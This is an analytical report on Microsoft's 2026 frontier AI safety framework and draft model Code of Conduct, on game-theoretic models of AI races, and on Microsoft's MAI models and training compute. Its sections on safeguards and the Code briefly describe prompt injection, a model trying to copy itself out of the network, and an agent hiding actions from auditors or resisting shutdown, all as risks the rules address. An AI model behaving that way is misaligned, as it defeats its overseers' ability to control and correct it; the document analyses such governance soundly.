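For weapons and cyberattacks, the risk levels depend on who gets help and how much. A model is a medium weapons risk if it gives some help to a PhD-level expert working on a known threat. It is a high risk if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with a general scientific education working on a known threat, or to an expert working on a new one. A high cyber rating requires meaningful help to attackers of low to medium skill, for example by finding chains of unknown software flaws that let them attack critical infrastructure. Microsoft doesn't put a number on "meaningful".

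Microsoft's framework sets no risk levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test models for both before deployment and how much risk to accept. A model therefore cannot receive a high rating for loss of control, and the part of the framework that most resembles Suleyman's promise does not specify when anyone must act.

### The safeguards

Microsoft calls security its first priority. Every model that enters the early screening gets baseline protection. For a high-risk model, the protection must stop most criminal hacking groups and insiders. Microsoft encrypts the weights of such a model, limits who can reach them and tests its defenses by having people try to steal them. For a critical model, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network. It admits that security practices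 for that level need more work.

To make its models safer to use, Microsoft also trains them to refuse dangerous requests, documents what they can and cannot do, monitors for abuse, and may give a new model to a small group of trusted users first.

Most of these measures protect against people rather than against the models themselves. Refusal training can stop a model from explaining how to culture anthrax, but it does little to prevent an agent from causing damage while carrying out an innocent request. Monitoring and gradual release are more useful against that risk. Microsoft presents the limits on data leaving the network as protection for the weights, but they could also help contain a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere.

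### The pause clause and the people who decide

The framework also contains Microsoft's closest equivalent to a written stopping rule. If the company finds a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will "pause development and deployment" until safeguards can address the risk. Because the clause covers development, Microsoft's written rules restrict more than finished products. The clause isn't tied to the rating levels, so Microsoft could invoke it for loss of control even though that category has no thresholds.

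The clause is still weaker than what Suleyman promised in December 2025. He wanted proof of safety before work continued on a system that might escape human control. Under the clause, work continues until someone has identified a risk and concluded that the safeguards are inadequate. If nobody knows whether such a system is safe, work would stop under Suleyman's promise but continue under the clause.

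Microsoft also does not specify whether a pause in development would halt one model or every larger model planned after it. The framework does not name anyone who must order a pause.

The rules are clearer about who decides on a release. Staff send the test results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. In the recommendation, staff have to argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The officers make the final decision and judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do.

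The framework gives no one outside Microsoft a veto. The procedure is open to internal audit and board oversight, so directors could presumably intervene, but Microsoft describes no process for them to review or block a particular release. Employees can report concerns anonymously, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation. These provisions may matter more than they appear to, because employees are the most likely to know if managers have ignored a bad test result.

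### A model rated "high" on autonomy

Suppose Microsoft uses 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train the hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model described above, and plans to sell it in Europe as an agent for office work and programming. The training compute exceeds the EU's threshold, so Microsoft has to screen the model.

During pre-training, the model does well on software engineering but unremarkably on planning and tool use. Microsoft notes the result and continues training. After post-training, the model scores far higher on both planning and tool use, and the testers order a deeper assessment. They connect it to a code editor, a browser and a set of company files, and let several copies share the work. It completes projects that would take a person four days and fixes its own mistakes. The testers rate it high rather than critical because it can't run a whole AI research programme.

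Microsoft now restricts access to the model's weights and asks a security team to try to steal them. Then it has to bring the model's risk rating down to medium. This is hard because the risk comes from the model's autonomy, which is also what customers would pay for, and training the model to refuse questions about weapons doesn't reduce that autonomy.

The framework can be read in two ways here. Microsoft says that, after adding safeguards, it will re-evaluate the model to make sure its *capabilities* rate low or medium. Taken strictly, that would require making the agent less capable, until it needed human help with anything complicated. But Microsoft also says the safeguards are meant to keep the model's *risk* at low or medium. On that reading, Microsoft could leave the model's ability alone and limit its use. The product might stop every few hours for a person's approval and have no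 access to payments or passwords. The testers would then rate the restricted product, even though the model inside it could still work alone for four days.

The second interpretation is more practical, and Microsoft would probably choose it. It is also easier to get around, because a customer who uses the model through an API can write software that approves each step automatically. The testers would have to consider this, and might insist on limits that Microsoft enforces on its own servers.

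If they are satisfied, they recommend release, and the executive officers decide whether to approve it. The officers might first release the model to a few trusted customers. If Microsoft later lets customers fine-tune the model, the framework requires a new deep assessment, because fine-tuning could change the risk.

If no safeguard works, the pause clause applies, and Microsoft should neither release the model nor develop it further. But by then training is largely over and the weights exist. The framework leaves unclear whether Microsoft's own engineers could keep using the model, which would matter a good deal if they were using it to build its successor.

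### What changed from the 2025 version

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) already contained the pause clause, word for word, and the same autonomy thresholds. It tracked only weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The 2026 revision also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation, and adds a screening after post-training. Microsoft had previously promised to publish updates "where appropriate", and now promises to publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them.

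Other changes loosened the rules. In 2025, Microsoft committed to repeating the deep assessment of a model at least every six months. Now it repeats the assessment only after a material change that affects the deployed model's risk, though the lighter screening continues every six months. It also reviews the framework at least once a year instead of twice. The earlier text mentioned automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, meaning the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The 2026 text omits this, but it was only an example of monitoring, so Microsoft may well still do it.

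The effect on scope is mixed. The old version set its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which the 200-billion-parameter model would not have reached. The European threshold is ten times lower. But Microsoft also used to screen any model that its teams were "optimizing for frontier capabilities", however little compute it used, which would have covered nearly everything the superintelligence team builds for the frontier. Under the new rule, an unusually efficient model might be very capable and still fall below the legal thresholds. Microsoft's screening could also shrink if lawmakers narrow those laws, even if the company leaves its own rules unchanged.

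Microsoft has also dropped its definition of "frontier capabilities", the condition for a deep assessment. In 2025, the term meant a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six general abilities, or beyond-frontier performance in most of them. A model that only matched its competitors did not qualify, which would have suited a company that was still catching up. Since nothing has replaced the definition, testers can now choose whether to examine such a model.

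According to the change log, Microsoft made the revision largely because of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the Californian and New York laws. Lawmakers seem to have prompted the new categories, along with Microsoft's own thinking about superintelligence.

### The draft Code of Conduct

Microsoft AI published the Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026 as a draft and gave the public six weeks to comment. It is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). The draft covers what the models themselves should do, while a separate code of conduct governs how customers may use Microsoft's business AI services.

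The overriding objective of Microsoft's AI code of conduct is that people keep meaningful control over AI, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). A model must fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the Code, according to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026). For example, if an agent moving a company's files could finish only by hiding part of what it did from the company's auditors, it should leave the job undone.

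The Code also ranks instructions. Its own rules come first, followed by the policies of the operator (the business that builds a product on the model), and then the user's preferences. Text that a model finds in a web page, a file or a message from another AI system has no authority by default. This defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material an agent will read.

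Under Microsoft's rules on control, a model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or conceal its actions from human auditors. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, adds that a model may not hide its reasoning. Autonomous work must have an agreed stopping point, after which the model needs new permission to continue or restart. An agent should have no more access to a system than it needs, and it should show people any operation with lasting effects before running it.

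Woollacott's list of outright bans includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, violent or sexually explicit content, offensive cyber operations and attempts to evade human oversight.

Most of the Code's requirements are alignment rather than containment, since they work only if the model has learned to follow them. Suleyman puts containment first, so by his own standard the Code cannot be the main safeguard. Minimum privilege comes closest to containment, because engineers can enforce it from outside the model by withholding access.

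One advantage of the Code over the framework is that many of its rules are easy to test. An outsider with access can tell an agent to stop and see whether it does. Testing whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to a would-be bomb-maker is much harder. Hennis advises companies to treat the Code as evidence of Microsoft's intentions and compare a model's behaviour against it, but not to treat it as a control in itself.

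The September text of the Code is a draft. Microsoft has promised a revised version in late 2026 to guide model development from 2027. It is unclear whether that revision has appeared, and the final wording may differ. Hennis notes that Microsoft calls the Code a "north star", not a guarantee of how models perform today, and that it does not replace safety or legal procedures. The Code applies only to MAI models, including those that other businesses deploy. A customer using GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, could therefore lose the Code's protection when another company's model does the work.

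### Limits on the pursuit of superintelligence

Neither document bars Microsoft from pursuing superintelligence. In the draft Code, Microsoft predicts that superintelligent systems will surpass people at most tasks within the next decade. It calls "containing, controlling, and aligning" them one of the greatest challenges humanity has faced, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). The framework covers capabilities that could emerge in the short to medium term and leaves more speculative ones to research.

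Under the strict interpretation of the framework, Microsoft may release a model only once its capabilities rate medium or lower. It could never release a general superintelligence that could act on its own, because that system would exceed the medium level for autonomy. It could release something closer to the humanist superintelligence that Suleyman describes. A medical system, for example, might diagnose far better than any doctor and still rate low on autonomy, because its advice has no effect until a doctor acts on it. The strict interpretation therefore fits the humanist doctrine well. If safeguards instead only have to reduce the risk, Microsoft could release a far more general system, provided its officers trusted the controls.

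Microsoft chooses between these interpretations and makes most of the other judgements too. It defends its qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science of testing is young and that they work across different models and contexts. That defence is reasonable, because a fixed score can become meaningless within months once models start to pass the benchmark. But qualitative thresholds make it very hard for an outsider to show that Microsoft has rated a model wrongly, and the officers who settle doubtful cases work for the company that has paid for the training run.

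Two laws now provide some check on Microsoft's written rules. California's act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits materially false statements about whether they do. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so whether it covers Microsoft depends on the size of the company's own training runs. The EU's act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Unlike an interview with Suleyman, these laws, where they apply, give regulators a basis for asking whether Microsoft did what it said it would. Neither law limits how capable a model may become.

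Microsoft can also rewrite the framework after a review by its Chief Responsible AI Officer. Because it has up to 30 days to publish a material revision, it could remove the pause clause and resume a suspended project before the public knew. Once the revision was published, anyone who compared the versions would see the deletion, which would embarrass a company that has made control its selling point.

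## What formal models say about one more developer in the race

Microsoft's written rules bind only Microsoft. Its defenders mainly argue that a careful incumbent should help lead, but whether this makes the world safer depends on how rivals respond when another strong developer joins. Researchers have studied that response with mathematical models of races. The models can't measure how dangerous AI is, but they show when an extra competitor does harm and when it might help.

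### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. The team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.

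Only the winner's AI matters. It works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Skipping precautions can let a weak team overtake a strong one when µ is small, but it helps very little when µ is large.

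### How much safety a leader can afford

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D* and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can accept defeat, which gives it (1 − *e*)*s*, or it can cut its own precautions until it overtakes. To make up the gap, it has to choose a safety level below *s* − *D*, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − *D* to it. It therefore accepts defeat if

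(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader's payoff from winning is *s*, so it wants as much safety as it can get without losing. It chooses *D*/*e*, or total safety if *D* is at least *e*.

For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of a runner-up with *e* = 0.5 can set safety as high as 0.4 without being overtaken. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up would overtake, because that would get it nearly 0.4, compared with 0.3 for accepting defeat.

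Armstrong and colleagues give the same result but explain it in only a couple of sentences. Bova, Müller and Harack write out the payoffs behind it and use the same formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). However, if teams choose at the same time and *e* is below 1, any safety level from *D* to *D*/*e* can be stable, because the runner-up may have cut its precautions so far that it would regret winning. *D*/*e* is therefore an upper limit on the leader's safety level, which may end up lower.

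### From four teams to five

The arithmetic is simplest when µ and *e* are both 1, because the winner's safety then equals its lead. On average, *n* random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 equal pieces, so the expected gap between the top two teams is 1/(*n* + 1). Expected safety is therefore 1/5 with four teams and 1/6 with five, and the chance of disaster rises from 80 to about 83 percent. The paper's general formula for the risk, 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when µ is no greater than *e*, gives the same numbers.

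These percentages depend on the value chosen for µ and are not forecasts. Setting µ to 1 assumes that the weakest team could catch the strongest just by abandoning all its precautions. If µ is 5, the risk under the paper's formula is 33 percent with four teams and 39 percent with five. The fifth team still raises the risk, but from a much lower starting point.

### Why the entrant's rank matters

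Most entrants matter less than these averages suggest. A third-place team is further behind the leader than the runner-up is, so it would have to give up even more safety to overtake. If overtaking isn't worthwhile for the runner-up, it isn't worthwhile for the third team either. An entrant that ranks third or lower therefore doesn't change the winner's level of safety.

The table shows what happens when a fifth team joins four teams with capabilities of 0.60, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.10, all with *e* = 1.

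| Entrant's capability | Entrant's rank | Winner's lead and safety |
|---|---|---|
| No entrant | – | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | Fourth | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | Second | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | First | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | First | 0.35 |

An entrant that takes first place makes the race safer only if its lead is bigger than the previous leader's was. Here it would need a capability above 0.80.

The drop in expected safety from 0.20 to 0.17 comes entirely from entrants that rank second. A random fifth team has a three-in-five chance of ranking third or lower, which changes nothing. It has a one-in-five chance of ranking first, which also changes nothing on average, because the new lead is as likely to be larger than the old one as smaller. In the remaining fifth of cases, the entrant lands between the leader and the old runner-up. This splits a gap that averaged 0.33 in two, and the leader's expected safety falls to 0.17.

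If this model is roughly right, Microsoft does little harm as a distant follower and the most harm just behind the leader. It could go from harmless to dangerous within a year without changing its rules, depending on how its models compare with the best. A company that is catching up would likely pass through the most harmful position before taking the lead.

People who are losing may be less calm than the model assumes. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each participant ran an imaginary company against one anonymous competitor for about ten rounds and chose safe or unsafe development. Falling behind drove participants to choose unsafe development. In the model, a laggard's recklessness matters only if the laggard wins, but a real laggard's unsafe system could cause damage even if another developer wins.

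### What happens if one team is more careful

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same level of enmity and responds to its incentives. The responsible-incumbent argument is about a firm that differs from the others. The paper does not cover such a firm, but the model's payoffs are enough to work out some cases.

The *e* in *D*/*e* belongs to the runner-up, since the runner-up is the one tempted to overtake. The leader can therefore be safer if the runner-up doesn't mind losing, but its own willingness to see someone else succeed makes no difference. If each team has its own *e*, a third team that minds losing more than the runner-up can matter too. Suppose the runner-up is 0.1 behind the leader with *e* = 0.2, and the third team is 0.3 behind with *e* = 1. The leader could choose a safety level of 0.5 without tempting the runner-up to overtake, but only 0.3 without tempting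 the third team.

A firm could also be stricter and refuse to accept anything less than total safety, whatever its rivals do. Suleyman promised something close to this in December 2025. In the example with no entrant, suppose the leader, at 0.60, makes this commitment. It drops out of contention, leaving the teams at 0.40 and 0.35. The team at 0.40 then wins with a lead of 0.05, so safety falls from 0.20 to 0.05. If the runner-up makes the commitment instead, the leader's closest rival is the third team, which is 0.25 behind, and safety rises to 0.25.

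Microsoft's defenders are therefore right that a careful leader who stops may hand the race to someone worse. But a careful leader who keeps racing can be only as safe as its lead permits, and a close contest keeps it from acting on its good intentions. The firm in second place can do the most good by refusing to race, which is the opposite of what the defenders recommend.

### When teams know less about each other

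Laboratories can test each other's released models but usually can't see what their rivals are training. Armstrong and colleagues also solve their model of the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own.

A team that knows nothing has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If it cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also slightly raises the risk of disaster, which counts only if the team wins. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). A team that knows only its own capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams take the biggest risks.

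With µ = 1, the paper's formulas give these levels of expected safety:

| What each team knows | *e* = 1, four teams | *e* = 1, five teams | *e* = 0.5, four teams | *e* = 0.5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Its own capability | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Ignorance is safest in every column, which the paper calls an information hazard. Lower enmity helps in every row.

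The entrant's rank matters much less when rivals can't see it. Teams that know nothing about capability respond to the number of competitors, so a fifth team lowers everyone's safety even if it is the weakest. A well-funded Microsoft laboratory with secret results might therefore put pressure on the leaders before it has a strong model. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, for example, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

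Later work is less pessimistic about revealing rivals' capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that doing so has two opposing effects on risk. This makes sense because states that learn they are far apart have less reason to cut corners on safety than states that learn they are level.

### When a firm thinks it is safer than its rivals

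*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) comes closest to modelling the responsible-incumbent argument. Two players decide when to deploy a very powerful AI. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, and a catastrophe hurts both equally. If both are equally likely to cause one, the expected harm lowers the payoffs from going first and going second by the same amount, so it gives neither player a reason to wait, however severe the catastrophe.

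If a firm thinks it is safer than its rival, the expected loss from a catastrophe no longer cancels out when it compares deploying with waiting. Suppose deployment costs 20, the AI is worth 15 and each firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe. A firm thinks it has a 90 percent chance of deploying safely and its rival only 80 percent. If it deploys first, it expects 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −16.5. If it waits and the rival deploys, it expects −0.2 × 100 = −20. So it deploys, even though it expects a loss. If it thought the rival was equally safe, it would expect to lose only 10 by waiting, so it would wait.

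Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in perceived safety, so the firms that fear disaster most have the strongest reason to hurry. If the loss in the example were 200 instead of 100, the advantage of going first would grow from 3.5 to 13.5.

The premium depends on how safe a firm believes it is, and two rivals can each believe they are the safer one. Even a firm that really is safer can do harm by rushing, because in this model the chance of a safe AI grows with the time spent on safety research. If rushing cuts the firm's chance of building a safe AI from 90 to 75 percent, people would have been better off with a rival whose chance was 80 percent. Tan cites statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of this reasoning, and Microsoft's defenders argue similarly.

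The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that a player who waits will see its rival deploy at the same moment and with the same risk, so waiting protects nobody. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop this assumption and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. When the hazard is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

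The leader has more options in this model than in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the restrained equilibrium, it moves a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The follower keeps racing. If the two draw level, both pause unless they are too far past the safe point, in which case they race.

This is probably the best theoretical support for wanting a careful firm in front, because a pause by the leader reduces the danger. It offers little support for a careful firm that is behind, because a follower's pause does not reduce the risk from the leader's model, and a follower that catches up can end the leader's pause. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rivals respond. This supports Suleyman's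 call for disclosure but conflicts with the information hazard in the older model, where teams choose only once and cannot reward a rival's restraint.

### A common rule, safety research and restraint by one lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one lab can achieve alone. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable, while a fixed 5 percent goes to safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

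A month of delay gives safety researchers time to learn, but it costs the lab money and some of its chance at the prize. An industry acting together would accept another month if it cut the total hazard by at least *r*, the monthly discount rate. A lab in a race of *N* labs demands a cut of

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is larger than *r* because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. The second reflects the customers it could win from rivals. With three labs, *r* = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing lab demands about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times what the industry would accept.

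| Who is racing | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The fifth lab changes nothing here because the other four are already going as fast as they can. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the labs divide a fixed amount of hazard among them. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, total risk rises with every lab up to five, even in cases where each lab slows down.

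The risk levels depend on the model's inputs. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set κ so that three labs would devote half their computing power to capability. If the starting figure is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and also finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed.

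In Gan's three-lab race, one lab that slows to the common rule's pace lowers the risk from 75 to 57 percent. That is a large reduction for one company to achieve alone, but only 27 percent of what the rule achieves when it binds all three labs, because the other two still devote 35 percent of their computing power to capability. Under the model's formula for the prize, the slower lab's chance of winning falls from one in three to about one in eighty. If it instead cuts capability work to 10 percent of its computing power, the risk falls to 68 percent and its chance of winning is roughly one in five.

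Restraint can also backfire. When the race is nearly even, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. Otherwise they speed up. That threshold is three times with three labs and fifteen times with five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, their model implies that rivals should slow down when a firm credibly commits to more safety and less speed. According to the same account, a government project built for safety could also make private firms more cautious. That is the closest any of these models comes to a helpful new entrant, but a company with shareholders would find it much harder to make a credible promise to put safety ahead of speed.

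In Gan's model, more safety work lowers the risk, but the labs offset part of the gain by speeding up. When every lab must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the labs take more computing power from their customers and raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limits their speed. Making safety research a quarter more productive, as sharing it between labs might do, lowers the risk under racing from 75 to 66 percent. It would have fallen to 63 percent if the labs had not sped up in response.

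The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, has the same weakness. It provides for safety controls and outside audits but does not limit speed, so Gan expects it to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race. Most of Microsoft's written rules would also do little to slow a race, except for the pause clause.

Having all labs immediately publish every capability finding would work better, because none could get ahead. In the model, they would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Nadella's support for open-source models doesn't go nearly that far. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same publications.

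### Where Microsoft does not fit the models

Most of these models treat developers as separate firms that want to beat each other. But Microsoft also owns part of a rival, sells that rival's AI models and rents it computers.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, about 27 percent in October 2025, should lower its enmity (*e*) towards OpenAI. If, very roughly, Microsoft valued an OpenAI victory at 27 percent of its own, *e* would be 0.73. With a lead of 0.10 over Microsoft, OpenAI could then maintain safety of 0.14, compared with 0.10 if Microsoft's *e* were 1. Bova and colleagues find a similar effect when firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If every firm pledged half and considered the donations half as bad as a disaster, an *e* of 1 would fall to 0.67, and a firm with a lead of 0.20 could maintain safety of 0.30.

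But Microsoft's stake in OpenAI can reduce only Microsoft's enmity. If Microsoft led and OpenAI came second, OpenAI's enmity would set the limit, and the stake gives OpenAI no reason to be less averse to losing. It also doesn't make Google or Anthropic less averse to losing to either company.

The models also assume that developers' systems are separate, but Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models, so a flaw in one company's systems could appear in the other's. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms whose technologies tend to be safe or unsafe together. They find that the more closely the risks are linked, the more likely the firms are to deploy too early, because each expects that if its own system is safe, the rival's will be too and will compete with it. They also find that when one firm's launch reveals a lot about the other's risk, each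 may wait for the other to go first, and too few firms deploy.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it isn't fully paid for the benefits its safety work brings to others. Microsoft is in the competing firms' position when it builds products on OpenAI's models and in the supplier's when it sells its own.

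Microsoft's cloud business matters most for the argument about rank. Armstrong and colleagues take each team's capability as given, but Microsoft rents computers to OpenAI and so affects what OpenAI can build. If those computers help a runner-up catch up, the leader's advantage, *D*, shrinks, and the leader can take fewer precautions without losing the race. If they help a leader pull away, *D* grows and the leader can take more. Microsoft can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous even if its own models never rank better than third.

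## The models Microsoft has trained since 2025

In the race models, a new competitor does the most harm when it is just behind the leader and little harm when it is far behind. Microsoft's own AI models were far behind in August 2025. By November 2026, the company had trained one that predicts text about as well as a recent OpenAI model, though Microsoft's best general reasoning product was still at least nine months behind.

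### From MAI-1-preview to Build 2026

Microsoft AI released MAI-1-preview, a general text model, in August 2025, two months before the new OpenAI contract let Microsoft pursue AGI. It trained the model on about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Dataconomy (2025). On LMArena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, MAI-1-preview ranked 13th for text, behind models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft planned to use the model for some text features in Copilot.

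Most of the releases over the next nine months were narrower tools. The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio* lists an image generator in March 2026, followed in April by a cheaper version and a transcription model priced at $0.36 per hour of audio.

At its Build conference on 2 June 2026, Microsoft announced seven models. Five handled images, transcription or speech. The other two were MAI-Thinking-1, a general reasoning model, and MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small coding model for GitHub Copilot. Willison (2026) found from its model card that MAI-Code-1-Flash has 137 billion parameters but uses only 5 billion at a time. Tech Times' *Microsoft's First In-House Coding Model Beats Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026) relays Microsoft's claim that the model beat Haiku, Anthropic's small model, on four coding benchmarks, by 16 points on one of them. But in the launch post, as updated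 on 8 June, Suleyman called it "comparable to Haiku but cheaper".

### How Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft disclosed far more about MAI-Thinking-1 than about its other models. Microsoft AI's long technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. MAI-Thinking-1 uses 8 of the 512 in each layer that has them. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion for any one token, so it needs much less computation than if it used them all.

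Microsoft first trained a base model, MAI-Base-1, on about 8,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. The base model learned from 30 trillion tokens of text, then from another 3.55 trillion that emphasised science, mathematics and code. Under the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, this took

6 × (3.47 × 10¹⁰) × (3.355 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, at which Microsoft's framework would require screening. Microsoft did not disclose how much compute later training added, so the total may still have passed the threshold.

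The later training was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems that software can grade. The model first makes 16 attempts at a problem. Microsoft drops the problem if the share of correct answers falls outside a set range, since a model learns little from a problem it always or never solves. Otherwise, the model makes 128 more attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored above average. Producing the attempts takes most of the computing. In Microsoft's largest run, 4,096 chips produced attempts while 768 updated the model.

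Microsoft calls its whole process a "hill-climbing machine". Before it adopts a new design, it trains a series of small models and fits the curve

*L* = *AC*^(−α) + *E*,

where *L* is the model's prediction error, *C* is training compute and *E* is the error that no amount of compute removes. The curve lets researchers estimate how much more compute the old design would need to match the new one. If the old design needs 30 percent more, and the advantage persists as the models grow, Microsoft adopts the change and measures the next idea against it. Small gains therefore accumulate. The method works for medicine or coding, but equally well for making a general model more capable.

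Microsoft AI also avoided distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's output. Distillation is faster, but according to the report, the resulting models are harder to keep improving. If Microsoft had only wanted a cheap substitute for OpenAI's models, the obvious approach would have been to distill them, provided its contract allowed that.

The report compares the finished model with two leading ones of early 2026, using the scores their developers published:

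| Benchmark | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97.0 | 99.8 | – |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 52.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks at a command line) | 46.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 |

Microsoft's headline claim was that the model matched Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, which is nearly true. The gap on Terminal-Bench is much larger, at 19 points. Microsoft AI notes that it did not train the model on that kind of task, and it used a very simple setup for the test, so the gap may exaggerate the difference in underlying ability. But a customer who wants an agent to work at a command line would still notice the difference.

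Microsoft also had raters compare answers to 1,276 tasks without knowing which model wrote each answer. The raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model, by 49 to 45 percent, but preferred Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1 by 52 to 43 percent. Microsoft acknowledges in the report that MAI-Thinking-1 "does not lead the field".

### MAI-Base-2 and the November models

Microsoft announced a much larger base model, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion at a time. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that training took 38 days on 16,000 GB200 chips.

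By a rough estimate, the run took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming each chip performed about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is plausible for this generation. That is about seven times the compute used for MAI-Base-1 and well above the EU's threshold. It is about half of California's threshold of 10²⁶, but the chips could have run twice as fast with lower-precision arithmetic, and reinforcement learning will add more. Microsoft is therefore close to the amount of compute at which California's law would apply to it.

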